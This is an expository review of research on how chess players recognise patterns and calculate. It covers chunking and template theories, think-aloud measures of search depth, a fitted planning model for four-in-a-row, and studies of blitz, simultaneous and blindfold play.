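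Recognition greatly reduces the number of lines a player has to search. If every position offered as many legal moves as Position A, a three-ply search would cover more than 175,000 lines. If recognition suggests three moves in each position, the search covers 27.

The process can repeat. The player imagines making the suggested move and holds the new position in what Chase and Simon called the mind's eye. Patterns in that position suggest new moves, including replies for the opponent. A line several plies deep is then a series of separate acts of recognition, one for each imagined position.

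Under this theory, the first move that comes to mind need not involve any lookahead, because the rule links a formation on the board to a move and leaves out the opponent's reply. A player at this stage would not pass even the representation test until they started making moves in the mind's eye. Chase and Simon's own data suggest an exception. When players recalled whole games, the stronger ones also remembered longer runs of moves as single units, so a first move may come to mind with its continuation.

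To estimate how many chunks a master needs, Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program called MAPP, which imitated the recall task. It sorted groups of pieces through a discrimination net, a tree of tests on their features, and stored a label for each group it recognised in a small short-term memory. MAPP recalled more than Class A players but less than masters. Extrapolating from its results, Simon and Gilmartin concluded that a grandmaster's recall requires between 10,000 and 100,000 stored chunks.

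Later writers usually say a master knows 50,000 chunks, about the number of words a competent English speaker knows. The comparison makes the figure plausible, since learning that many patterns would take years of practice, but nobody has counted a master's chunks. The estimate's upper end is ten times its lower end, and it comes from a program that did worse than the people it was meant to model.

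### What later experiments changed

Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for 3 to 10 seconds. In 12 of them, the strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, which had three players. If skill made no difference, a result at least as lopsided as 12 out of 13 would occur less than twice in a thousand times. Textbooks have nonetheless often repeated that masters have no advantage on random positions, partly because that claim neatly rules out the idea that masters have better general memory.

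The effect is small, though. Players rated 400 points higher recall about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a real one. Most of the individual experiments, with between 3 and 40 players each, were too small to detect the effect.

Chunking theory should have predicted a small advantage for stronger players on random positions from the start, because a player who has stored more patterns will more often find one that has turned up by accident. Gobet and Simon tested this in computer simulations, where recall of random positions rose slowly as the program learned more chunks from real games. They also checked whether masters were just guessing more, and found that masters tended to put fewer pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did. The advantage is harder to explain by a player's understanding of the position, because a random position has no plan or strategy to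 understand. In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters later tested 36 players on several kinds of randomised position and again found a skill effect of the kind that the revised chunking theory predicts.

Other findings forced bigger changes to the theory. In its original form, short-term memory holds about seven chunks, and storing a new chunk in long-term memory takes about eight seconds. A distracting task between seeing a position and rebuilding it should therefore erase most of a master's recall, but it reduces recall only slightly. Seeing several positions in a row should also exceed the capacity of a master's short-term memory. Gobet and Simon (1996) tested this in *Templates in chess memory* by showing players up to five positions for five seconds each. Recall dropped with every added position, but the strong players still remembered more than the theory allowed.

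One master then trained to remember more and more positions, and eventually recalled nine at once, with as many as 160 pieces in the right places. Chase and Simon had proposed chunks of at most seven pieces, so seven chunks would account for only 49 pieces.

Chase and Simon had also underestimated the size of chunks, partly because their players picked up the pieces by hand and could hold only so many at once. When Gobet and Simon repeated the experiments on a computer in *Expert Chess Memory*, they again found the two-second border, but the chunks of masters and grandmasters were much larger, averaging up to seventeen pieces.

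Gobet and Simon revised the theory to fit these results. They proposed that when a player meets a chunk very often, it grows into a template, a larger structure with a fixed core and open slots. A template for a common opening might fix the pawns and the castled king and leave slots for the pieces whose squares vary from game to game. Filling a slot is much faster than learning a new chunk, so a master can store most of a position in long-term memory within seconds.

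Gobet's *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* lists three ways templates should also help players choose moves. With templates, a player can store positions quickly during a search, search among types of position as well as among moves, and fill in details that fade from the mind's eye. Filling in details would matter most in long lines, where the imagined position differs most from the one on the board.

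Gobet and his colleagues have built these ideas into a computer model called CHREST (Chunk Hierarchy and REtrieval STructures). The program scans a large database of positions from master games and builds a network of chunks and templates. Stopping the training earlier or later gives smaller or larger networks, which represent weaker or stronger players. CHREST's visual short-term memory holds three chunks, and each mental operation takes a fixed amount of simulated time. With these limits, researchers have used it to simulate recall of real and random positions, as well as players' eye movements during the first five seconds. The limits make the model easier to test than a verbal theory, but its main successes are in simulating how players perceive and remember positions, which does not by itself explain how they choose moves.

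### Seeing several relations at once

In Chase and Simon's experiments, players took in a position one chunk at a time, at about two seconds per chunk. Perception within a single glance can be faster and broader. Eyal Reingold, Neil Charness and colleagues studied it in *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players* (2001), using a three-by-three board with a king and one or more enemy pieces. Players had to decide whether the king was in check.

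Experts moved their eyes less often than weaker players and looked more often at the space between pieces, as if taking in several at once. In another experiment, experts could take in a larger area of the board than weaker players when the position was real, but not when it was random, so they did not simply have better eyesight.

A companion paper by Reingold, Charness and colleagues, *Perceptual Automaticity in Expert Chess Players* (2001), directly tested whether experts process relations in parallel. Adding a second possible attacker made weaker players slower to decide that the king was safe, but did not slow experts. The experimenters then coloured one of two attackers and asked only about that one. Experts took longer to say that the coloured piece was not giving check when the other piece was, which suggests that they processed the other piece even though they were supposed to ignore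 it.

A check means that a piece could capture the king on its next move. So experts can perceive at least one ply of what may come next without imagining moves one by one. The experiments used very few pieces and a yes-or-no question, and they do not show that anyone perceives a three-ply line this way.

### Holding's objection

Dennis Holding, who had criticised the size of de Groot's experiment, also rejected the chunking theory. In a 1985 book and a 1992 article, he argued that strong players win because they search better, evaluate positions better and know more about chess in general. He called this theory SEEK, for search, evaluation and knowledge. Gobet and Simon answered him point by point in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (1998).

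Holding's most direct evidence was an experiment he ran with Robert Reynolds in 1982. Players ranging from novices to experts saw partly random positions for a few seconds and tried to rebuild them. Skill made no difference to recall. The players then searched for the best move in the same positions, and the stronger players did better. Holding argued that if the positions contained no familiar patterns, recognition could not explain why the stronger players chose better moves.

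Gobet and Simon replied that the recall test covered only the position on the board. In their theory, recognition applies again at every position the player imagines, so patterns could still help later in the search. This answers the experiment only in part, because after three or four plies most of the pieces still stand on their random squares, and an imagined position is hardly more familiar than the one on the board. Recognition would have to work through small tactical patterns that a few moves can create, such as knight forks.

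The experiment's best players were only experts, and the later review of random positions suggests that it could easily have missed a small difference in recall. Even so, its result is a real difficulty for the view that the patterns in the starting position account for all of a strong player's advantage.

Several of Holding's other objections concerned the chunks themselves:

- *Most chunks are pawns, which suggest few moves.* Gobet and Simon answered that pawn formations tell players where the other pieces belong, as in the case of the isolated pawn. Players thinking aloud often comment on them.
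- *Chunks are too small to be useful.* They partly agreed, and pointed to the larger chunks and templates of the revised theory.
- *The estimate of 50,000 is too high.* Holding thought that one chunk could cover the same formation wherever it stands on the board. But players recall positions less well after an experimenter shifts or mirrors the pieces, so they seem to store a formation together with its location.
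- *The theory neglects words.* Occupying a player's spatial memory or general attention impairs both recall and problem solving, while keeping the voice busy does not. Chess thinking is apparently not mainly verbal.

Holding also claimed that the chunking theory leaves out search, but Chase and Simon's *The mind's eye in chess* describes search at length. Gobet and Simon added that SEEK has no mechanism for selective search. Holding proposed that a master quickly finds a goal and searches around it, but he didn't explain how the master finds the goal. To show how much recognition can do alone, Gobet and Simon pointed to masters' strong play in speed chess and in games against many opponents at once.

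They accepted that stronger players search slightly deeper on average, and said that their theory predicts this too, because recognition makes each further ply easier. That prediction makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because measuring search depth cannot decide between two theories that both predict deeper search. Evidence that recognition selects moves has to come from cases where the familiar move and the best move differ.

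The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma gave players problems with two ways to force checkmate, a short one that was unusual and a longer one that followed a well-known pattern. The players tended to choose the longer one. If they had compared the two lines by length, they would have preferred the short one, so the familiar pattern seems to have determined which line they found first.

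## How deep strong players calculate when depth is measured

Most studies since de Groot's and Gobet's have found that stronger players look further ahead, but how much further depends heavily on the position. The later studies used harder positions, wider ranges of players and, in one case, a different game. Average depth also rose with skill in Gobet's Swiss sample. Writers on chess often cite de Groot's study as showing that grandmasters look no further ahead than amateurs, but his small comparison of grandmasters with experts doesn't support so broad a claim.

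In a study published in 1981, Neil Charness asked players rated between 1284 and 2004 to think aloud over chess positions. According to Campitelli (2003), in *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise*, average depth in that sample rose by 0.5 plies for every 200 rating points, and maximum depth by 1.5. Across the 720 points between the weakest player and the strongest, average depth therefore rose by about 1.8 plies and maximum depth by about 5.4. The average grows more slowly partly because it includes the short lines that even strong players drop when they find that a move fails.

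Charness suggested that depth stops growing at about expert level, a rating of 2000, which would reconcile his results with de Groot's. But his best player was rated 2004, so his sample could not show any levelling off.

Saariluoma's 1990 study fits less well with the idea that search depth increases steadily with playing strength. His players were rated from 1900 to 2500, and the International Masters and grandmasters sometimes searched less deeply than the masters below them. On tactical positions, the masters examined 52 positions on average and the stronger group only 23, according to a popular Chess.com article, *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess*. A low count can be a sign of strength, because a player who finds the winning line sooner has less reason to keep looking.

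Gobet's computer model SEARCH, which builds lines of play from stored chunks, predicts that depth rises quickly with the first chunks a player learns and then flattens out. Guillermo Campitelli, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Gobet, suspected that the choice of test position was hiding part of the difference between players.

### Four players and three hard positions

Campitelli tested a grandmaster rated 2550, an International Master rated 2500, an expert rated 2100 and a Class B player rated 1750. Each had up to 30 minutes per position and spoke into a tape recorder. The first position was de Groot's Position C, a complicated middlegame. The second was a composed endgame that mainly requires a wide search, and the third was a middlegame from a 1984 game that mainly requires a deep one. Campitelli gave the players de Groot's original instruction for Position C and told them that each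 of the other two positions had a single solution, which they had to find.

He counted the positions in each transcript both with and without repeats, and graded the chosen moves from 1 (bad) to 5 (best). The table gives each player's average over the three positions, except that the Class B player's column covers only two because a technical problem spoiled his third session.

| Average per position | Grandmaster | International Master | Expert | Class B |
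|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions considered | 370 | 405 | 153 | 88 |
| Different positions | 182 | 162 | 97 | 59 |
| Positions per minute | 12.3 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Average depth (plies) | 10.8 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Maximum depth (plies) | 25.0 | 23.7 | 17.7 | 10.5 |
| Quality of chosen move (1–5) | 4.3 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The thesis gives the grandmaster's average depth as 13.8 plies, which seems to be a mistake. His averages for the three positions were 4.8, 8.5 and 19.0, and their mean is 10.8, while 13.8 is the mean of the last two. The higher figure makes the grandmaster appear well ahead of the International Master, but they were nearly level. Campitelli also used 13.8 to estimate that average depth grows by 2.4 plies for every 200 rating points. With 10.8, the same calculation gives about 2 plies, which is still four times what Charness found. Maximum depth grew by 3.4 plies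 per 200 points, compared with Charness's 1.5.

Each of these estimates comes from a line fitted to four players, so the exact slopes are not very reliable. The gap between the two masters and the other two players is more convincing because it appears in every measure of search. The masters also searched more than three times as fast as de Groot's grandmasters had, in line with Connors and colleagues' findings. Nothing in the four results suggests that depth stops growing at expert level.

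The masters often returned to positions they had already considered. Repeats made up about half of the positions the grandmaster mentioned and about 60% of the International Master's, against roughly a third for the two weaker players. In the endgame transcript, the International Master repeated positions because he kept restarting his analysis from the same move. His first 11 stretches of analysis began with three other moves, and the remaining 32 all began with bishop to g5, followed at first by one black reply and later mostly by another. The first of these 32 stretches was two plies long, and the longest line, 18 plies, came in the 37th of his 43 stretches. He then played bishop to g5, which was correct.

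This is progressive deepening again, but it is more orderly than Cortlever's. Campitelli thought the International Master was following Kotov's advice on candidate moves. The grandmaster admitted that his own analysis of one position was very disorganised.

### Why the position changes the answer

The averages hide large differences between the positions. In Position C, the grandmaster's average depth was 4.8 plies and the expert's 4.6. In the endgame, the expert searched deepest, averaging 10.2 plies with a longest line of 21, while the grandmaster averaged 8.5 with a longest line of 19. Both found the right move. The masters searched much deeper than the expert only in the 1984 middlegame, where the grandmaster averaged 19 plies and the International Master 16.3, against the expert's 7.2. The grandmaster followed one line for 39 plies, about twenty moves by each side. The expert's longest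 line was 20 plies, and he stopped after 19 minutes and chose a poor move.

Experts looked as far ahead as grandmasters in the endgame, but grandmasters looked more than twice as far in the 1984 middlegame, so the measured gap depended on the position tested.

Part of the explanation is that Position A takes at most nine plies to solve, by Campitelli's count. A player who has reached the end of the winning line gains nothing by calculating further, so the strongest players stop at about the same depth as anyone else who gets there.

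Quiet positions also limit how deeply strong players calculate. If the side to move has three reasonable moves at every ply, a ten-ply line is one of 59,049, and the opponent will probably leave it after a move or two. A strong player therefore does better to look a few plies ahead and judge the resulting position. When checks, captures and threats force nearly every reply, a twenty-ply line may have only a handful of side branches, and its last position can decide which move to play now. Long calculation is useful in such positions, but players differ in whether they can do it.

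To calculate deeply, a player has to keep an imagined board accurate while the real one stays unchanged. Campitelli tested this ability in the same four players. They studied a position for 20 seconds and then read a sequence of moves on a screen, three seconds for each, while the pieces in the diagram stayed where they were. At intervals they were shown the names of six squares and had to say what now stood on each. The grandmaster was right 84% of the time, the International Master 68%, the expert 43% and the Class B player 24%. When geometric shapes replaced the pieces and moved at random, the scores fell to between 20% and 34%, so the strong players' advantage depended mostly on their knowledge of chess. A player who can correctly identify only one square in four after a series of moves can't learn much from calculating twelve plies ahead.

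Depth also depends on how much effort a player puts in. De Groot gave Position C to five players, and Campitelli worked out their search figures from De Groot's book. Euwe thought for 7 minutes, mentioned 25 positions and looked at most 6 plies ahead. Tartakower took 15 minutes, mentioned 45 positions and reached 9 plies. On the same problem, Campitelli's Class B player mentioned 90 positions and reached 12 plies, and his grandmaster mentioned 310 and reached 17.

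These measurements do not show that a 1750-rated player calculates better than Euwe, a former world champion. Euwe evidently did not try to calculate as much as he could, or did not need to. In two of the five old transcripts, de Groot had to remind the player to imagine a tournament game. De Groot's handwritten notes may also have missed some positions, although Gobet's tape-recorded sessions on Position A gave similar numbers. Campitelli's two masters used their full 30 minutes on every position and would have continued with Position C if allowed.

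In *Adaptive expert decision making*, a paper that seems to draw on the same sessions, Campitelli and Gobet (2004) report that strong masters' figures for depth, speed and number of positions were sometimes ten times higher than in earlier studies. They conclude that earlier researchers had "vastly underestimated experts' search potential". Strong players can calculate far deeper than weaker ones when a position demands it and they are willing to work, but these results don't show that grandmasters calculate this deeply on an ordinary move.

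### Inferring depth from the moves

All these figures depend on what players said aloud, and a strong player may see more than he says. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) instead fitted a computer model to players' moves and measured how far the model had to look ahead to choose as the players did. They used a simpler game because chess is too complicated for this method.

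Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row in any direction wins. The game has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ possible unfinished positions, enough that planning several plies (single piece placements) ahead helps.

The model starts from a quick evaluation of a position $s$, like a chess player's count of the pieces:

$$V(s) = V_{\text{centre}}(s) + c_{\text{black}} \sum_i w_i f_i(s, \text{black}) - c_{\text{white}} \sum_i w_i f_i(s, \text{white}) + \varepsilon$$

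A high value is good for Black. $V_{\text{centre}}$ rewards pieces near the middle of the board. Each $f_i$ is 1 if a particular pattern appears at a particular place and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is the weight of that pattern. The four kinds of pattern are two pieces side by side with room to make four, two pieces with a gap, three in a row with the fourth square empty, and four in a row. The constants $c$ let a pattern's weight depend on whose turn it is, since three in a row lets the player to move win at once but is only a threat for the other player. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is random noise.

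The model then builds a tree of continuations by repeating these steps:

1. Go to the end of the principal variation found so far.
2. Add every legal move from there and evaluate the resulting positions.
3. Prune, meaning discard, every move that is worse than the best one by more than a threshold $\theta$.
4. Carry the values back up the tree, taking the highest value when Black is to move and the lowest when White is.
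5. Stop with probability $\gamma$, or else start again.

Suppose Black has two candidate moves, worth 2.3 and 1.8. The model first expands the better one and finds three replies for White, which lead to positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White would choose the first, so the value of Black's move drops from 2.3 to 0.3. The other candidate, still at 1.8, is now ahead, so the model expands it next. The tree therefore grows deep along promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere.

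To imitate human oversights, the model also drops each pattern with a fixed probability before the search begins, and a dropped pattern stays missing throughout the tree. The model can then prune a move that wins immediately, just as people sometimes overlook one.

For each player, van Opheusden and colleagues looked for the settings that made the model most likely to produce that player's moves. The best settings depend on how far ahead the player looks. If a player regularly avoids moves that lose by force four plies later, a model that stops after one round will keep predicting mistakes the player doesn't make, and a smaller $\gamma$, which gives larger trees, will fit better. They defined planning depth as the length of the principal variation in the resulting tree.

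The model predicted about 41% of held-out moves. Versions without tree search or without missed patterns did worse. The squares the model visited in its search also resembled the squares players looked at (a correlation of 0.54 across ten people in an eye-tracking test), and larger search trees went with longer thinking times. The gaze and timing data matter because moves alone cannot prove that a player searched for them.

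### Training and everyday play

Thirty people then played the game against the computer in five sessions. Planning depth rose by about 0.26 plies per session, or about one ply from the first session to the last. The players also missed fewer patterns, but the weights they gave to the patterns did not improve. Their rating rose by 90 points on the study's own scale. Van Opheusden's team attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, with a small loss from the weights. The players moved faster in later sessions, so the deeper planning did not come from thinking longer.

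In a separate experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. Planning depth was about 0.6 plies greater at 20 seconds than at 5, as expected if it measures how much a player computes. But the players did not play better with more time. According to the fitted model, they overlooked more patterns at 20 seconds, which cancelled the benefit of the deeper search. Like the Swiss expert's pawn push, this shows that looking further ahead does not guarantee better moves.

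Van Opheusden and colleagues tested whether the result holds outside the laboratory using games from a mobile app that 1.2 million people had played. They randomly picked 1,000 users with at least 100 games and compared each user's first 20 games with later blocks of 20. Planning depth rose by about 0.9 plies over the 100 games, and missed patterns again became rarer. The users' weights also improved, having started out worse than those of the laboratory players, who may have had little left to learn about them.

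The estimated depths, mostly between four and six plies, are higher than players' own accounts and earlier studies suggest. The model adds noise at every ply, so only the first few moves of its plan are at all definite. It also stops searching at random, and often continues when nothing could change its choice. When the researchers changed the model to stop once its decision had settled, the estimated depth fell. They could not tell from the moves exactly when people stop, but planning depth increased with experience under every stopping rule they tried, so the increase is better established than the depths themselves.

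### What carries over to chess

Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, a commentary on the study, accept that players searched deeper as they improved, but describe the game as relatively simple. The trained players had spent three and a half hours playing against the computer, while a chess master has spent thousands of hours on chess. Four kinds of pattern were enough to model the players' judgement, whereas a chess master may know tens of thousands of patterns. Van Opheusden's team expect chess experts to differ from novices in attention and search, as in their own game, but also in knowledge of features that take years to learn.

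The method has a further problem in chess, because the model chooses every move by evaluating positions and cannot recall a good one. If a player remembers that a certain formation wins by force in seven plies, the moves look like those of someone who calculated seven plies, and the fitted planning depth will probably be high. Van Opheusden and colleagues showed that the fitting procedure can distinguish planning depth from the weights of the patterns in the model, but they concede that nobody can rule out patterns that the model lacks. There may be few such patterns in four-in-a-row, but there would be a great many in chess, and a fit to the moves of Leela's network would have the same problem.

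Van Opheusden's team found a link between recognition and depth. They asked 19 trained players and 19 newcomers to rebuild positions after seeing them for 10 seconds. The trained players were better specifically at rebuilding the patterns the model uses to evaluate positions. The researchers suggest that people who perceive these patterns more clearly can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so search deeper. Their explanation is close to Gobet and Simon's view that recognition makes search possible, but it emphasizes speed more.

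Chess players, like the people who played four-in-a-row, also seem to decide sensibly when to stop. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) used more than 12 million online games to test whether players think longer in positions where further thought gains more. According to the Chess.com article *Science of Chess*, they measured this gain by having Stockfish choose a move at depth 1 and again at depth 15, then scoring both choices with the deeper search. The difference between the scores is the benefit of computation. It is zero when both searches choose the same move, as they would for an obvious recapture, and large when the right move looks bad at first, as a sacrifice does.

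Players spent more time on positions where thinking had a greater benefit, and this relationship was stronger among stronger players. It also became stronger when Russek and colleagues estimated the benefit only from what a player could have known before choosing. Time spent on one move is lost for the rest of the game. The researchers measured the effect of that loss, and a simple model that weighed it against the benefit of thinking reproduced the main features of the players' behaviour. They do not assume that players make this comparison consciously.

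Thinking time is only a rough measure of depth. A player can spend a minute looking for a fourth candidate move, or hesitating between two moves he has already analysed, without calculating any deeper. Still, the finding gives a good reason why depth figures vary so much between positions. Players calculate more where calculation helps, and strong players are better at recognising those positions. When Euwe stopped after 7 minutes and 6 plies on Position C, he may have decided that more analysis would not change his move.

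In the table below, average depth is the mean over all of a player's stretches of analysis, and maximum depth is the longest single line. GM stands for grandmaster and IM for International Master. Spoken depths come from what players said aloud, and inferred depths come from a model fitted to their moves.

| Study | Task | Evidence | Measure | Depth in plies, by skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot | Position A | Spoken | Average | GMs 5.4; experts 4.8 |
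| De Groot | Position A | Spoken | Maximum | GMs 6.8; experts 6.6 |
| De Groot | Position C | Spoken | Maximum | GMs 6 and 9; masters 15 and 14; women's champion 4 |
| Charness | Chess positions, ratings 1284–2004 | Spoken | Average | 0.5 more per 200 points |
| Charness | Same | Spoken | Maximum | 1.5 more per 200 points |
| Gobet | Position A | Spoken | Average | Masters 5.0; experts 4.6; Class A 3.7; Class B 2.9 |
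| Gobet | Position A | Spoken | Maximum | Masters 9.1; experts 8.9; Class A 9.0; Class B 6.1 |
| Campitelli | Position C | Spoken | Average | GM 4.8; IM 7.3; expert 4.6; Class B 3.0 |
| Campitelli | Position C | Spoken | Maximum | GM 17; IM 25; expert 12; Class B 12 |
| Campitelli | Composed endgame | Spoken | Average | GM 8.5; IM 7.9; expert 10.2; Class B 2.7 |
| Campitelli | Composed endgame | Spoken | Maximum | GM 19; IM 18; expert 21; Class B 9 |
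| Campitelli | 1984 middlegame | Spoken | Average | GM 19.0; IM 16.3; expert 7.2 |
| Campitelli | 1984 middlegame | Spoken | Maximum | GM 39; IM 28; expert 20 |
| van Opheusden and colleagues | Four-in-a-row, laboratory | Inferred | Average length of principal variation | About 1 more after five sessions |
| van Opheusden and colleagues | Four-in-a-row, mobile app | Inferred | Average length of principal variation | About 0.9 more over 100 games |

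## How well experts and Leela's network play with little or no calculation

Blitz chess should show how much of a strong player's skill remains without long calculation. Each player has about five minutes for the whole game, or 7.5 seconds a move over forty moves, whereas following a line for 39 plies, as Campitelli's grandmaster did, takes minutes. He mentioned 12.3 positions a minute while thinking aloud, and at that rate he would get through one or two before he had to move in blitz. Many psychologists have therefore used the quality of fast play to estimate how well players can do by recognition alone.

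The estimate is rough in both directions. People think faster than they talk, think during the opponent's turn, and can rush through a familiar opening to spend a minute on one critical move, so some search survives in blitz. But recognition suffers too. *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* reports that Gobet's SEARCH model, when given 150,000 chunks (roughly grandmaster level), drew 85% of the moves in its lines from chunks and templates and 15% from general rules of thumb. If people work at all like this, a player with less time to search also has fewer chances to recognise patterns.

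### Kasparov against whole teams

Several of the studies measure fast play in rating points. In the Elo system, a player rated $R_A$ should on average score

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

points per game against a player rated $R_B$, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A 100-point advantage predicts 64%, and a 200-point advantage 76%. Researchers can also use the formula in reverse. They take a player's score and his opponents' ratings, and work out the rating that would have predicted that score, which chess players call a performance rating.

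While he was world champion, Garry Kasparov played matches against national teams in which he faced four to eight strong opponents at once. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, used these matches to estimate how well he played with little time for lookahead. Tournament games allow about three minutes a move, so a player who divides that time equally among his boards has 45 seconds a move with four boards and about 22 with eight.

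Kasparov's performance in these matches was about 100 points below his tournament rating. Gobet and Simon called the difference slight and concluded that recognition accounts for most of a top grandmaster's strength. A 100-point drop is small compared with the gap between a grandmaster and a club player, but at the time it would have moved Kasparov from first place in the world to about tenth.

Lassiter (2000) commented on the paper in the same journal, in *The Relative Contributions of Recognition and Search-Evaluation Processes to High-Level Chess Performance*, and Gobet and Simon added four more matches in their reply. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst later complained that Gobet and Simon had not reported how much Kasparov's results varied. Gobet then reported a median performance of 2682, with the middle half of the matches spread over about 200 points.

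Such a spread is unsurprising in matches this short. A player who scores 4 out of 6 performs 120 points above his opponents' average rating, and one who scores 5 out of 6 performs 280 points above it, so a single extra win raises his performance rating by 160 points. Kasparov's rating of just over 2800 implied an expected score of roughly 75% in a match against four Israeli players whose ratings averaged just over 2600. The Independent's *Games* column called his actual result "extraordinary". The median over all the matches is steadier than any single result, but it comes from few games.

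A more serious problem for the conclusion is that players can calculate in 22 to 45 seconds. Campitelli's grandmaster, even while thinking aloud, searched fast enough to examine between four and nine positions in that time. Kasparov could also choose where to spend his time, and a player in his situation would sensibly steer for positions that need little calculation. The matches show that he played only modestly worse without most of his thinking time, but they don't show how he would have played with no search at all.

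### Do blitz results follow normal ratings?

Bruce Burns, later a co-author of the 2011 think-aloud study, looked at whole tournaments rather than a single exceptional player like Kasparov. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), he reasoned that if fast processes such as recognition account for much of the variation in chess skill, blitz results should correlate highly with normal ratings. He also expected blitz to narrow the differences between players, because it restricts search, but to do so less among stronger players.

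Three samples of blitz tournaments supported both predictions. In the sample with the strongest relationship, blitz results accounted for 81% of the variance in ratings (a correlation of 0.9), although the players had less than 5% of their normal time.

In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007), Frenk van Harreveld, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Han van der Maas tested whether strong players depend relatively more on fast processes, such as recognition, than weak players do. They compared results under different time limits on an online chess server and in world championship matches. In both, rating differences predicted the results less well as the time limits got shorter. They concluded that slow processes such as search are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

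Most of the conflict disappears once correlation is distinguished from the size of the rating gaps between players. Suppose five players have normal ratings of 2000, 2100, 2200, 2300 and 2400, and every gap between them shrinks by a quarter in blitz. Their blitz ratings still correlate perfectly with their normal ones, but a 200-point advantage becomes a 150-point advantage, which lowers the stronger player's expected score from 76% to 70%. A very high correlation is therefore compatible with the loss of predictive power that van Harreveld and colleagues found. Burns himself expected and found some narrowing of the gaps.

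They still disagree about whether the narrowing gets weaker at higher levels, and differences in their samples could matter. An open tournament includes players with a wide range of ratings, which raises any correlation with skill. Challengers for the world title all have similar ratings, so a few lucky games can make the predictions wrong. Short time limits may also make results more random simply because both players blunder more often. Rating differences would then predict results less well, regardless of which mental process had suffered.

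A high correlation between blitz and slow-game results would also be weak evidence for recognition, even if it were undisputed. People who study chess for ten years learn more patterns and get better at calculating. If calculation decided every slow game and recognition every blitz game, the same players would still tend to win at both.

### Counting mistakes

Another limitation of blitz results is that both players are short of time. If everyone's play got worse by the same amount, results and ratings wouldn't change. Measuring how much worse they play requires judging the moves themselves.

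In 1988, Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared games that masters and Class B players played at normal and blitz speed. Two grandmasters scored the moves, and the stronger players' moves seemed only slightly worse in the fast games. Chabris and Hearst objected that the grandmasters' scores did not distinguish the masters from the Class B players even in the normal games. Since the two groups were several hundred rating points apart, the scores could easily have missed a decline in the masters' play too.

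Chabris and Hearst used a computer program instead. In a 2003 paper they took the games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where top grandmasters played both rapid games and blindfold games, in which they could not see the pieces. They compared these with slow games between the same players and counted a blunder whenever the program judged a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than its own choice. Gobet, who wrote a reply to the paper, gives their results:

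| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | about 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | about the same as rapid | 7.63 |

The players blundered reliably less often in classical games than in either of the others. This also held when Chabris and Hearst raised the threshold for a blunder to 3, 6 or 9 pawns. In forty-move games, a player made about one blunder every five classical games and one every three or four rapid games. The rapid blunders were also about half a pawn bigger on average. Chabris and Hearst called the loss "definite and substantial" and took it as evidence against the view that recognition matters more than search.

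Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Thinking time fell by a factor of more than six, while blunders rose by only 36.5%, or fewer than two per thousand moves. He argued that such a cut should have harmed play far more if search were the key to expert play. He also admitted that nobody can say whether 36.5% is a large increase without knowing how often weaker players blunder or having a theory that predicts a number.

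His argument from the sixfold cut is weaker than it looks. The number of positions in a search grows exponentially with depth, so a player who searches one-sixth as many positions loses little depth. With three reasonable moves at each ply, the loss is $\log 6 / \log 3 \approx 1.6$ plies. Even a player who relied entirely on search might blunder only a little more often after losing a ply or two. The modest increase in blunders therefore fits both theories, and choosing between them would require knowing how many blunders each ply of depth prevents.

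The table's blunder counts probably also understate how much play worsens in rapid games. Gobet noted that the program picked up mainly gross tactical mistakes, while top players more often lose by accumulating small errors. Those small errors may also become more common in rapid games. He also objected that the statistical test Chabris and Hearst used assumes blunders are independent, when one blunder may make the next more likely and a few players may have made most of them.

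The blunder rate in the blindfold games did not differ reliably from that in the rapid games, so grandmasters apparently lose little when they have to keep the whole position in their heads. Gobet warned that they may have played more cautiously without sight of the board. Still, these results make it unlikely that their recognition depends on looking at real pieces.

The time-pressure studies suggest that strong players keep most of their strength with a sixth of the normal time or less, but lose enough to matter in games between equals. The apparent size of the loss depends on whether one measures the drop in rating against opponents with normal time, the number of blunders, or how well ratings predict results when both sides hurry.

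### The first move that comes to mind

Fast games still mix recognition with quick calculation. To study recognition more directly, Gary Klein, who had worked on the 1988 study, looked at the first move a player thinks of. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (1995), Klein, Wolf and colleagues asked players at two skill levels to think aloud about four positions, and grandmasters judged the quality of the moves. The first moves players mentioned were much better than random legal moves.

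This supports Klein's more general view that experienced people usually generate a workable option first and don't need to compare many. But it is a weak test of expertise, because most legal moves in a typical position are pointless, and anyone who knows what the pieces are for will do better than choosing at random.

A more demanding test compares the first move a player thinks of with the one the same player chooses after deliberating. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues did this in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (2012). They gave experts and less skilled tournament players tactical problems with a clear best move, and used a chess program to score the first move each player mentioned and the move they finally chose. Deliberation significantly improved the choice in both groups, on both easy and difficult problems.

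Experts gained from further thought even on easy problems, which suggests that expertise involves more than having better first ideas. But these were tactical problems, where calculation helps most, and the result may not carry over to quiet positions, where a strong player's first idea may be hard to improve on. The choice of positions explains much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. So does the standard of comparison, because a first move can be far better than chance and still worse than the move the player finds five minutes later.

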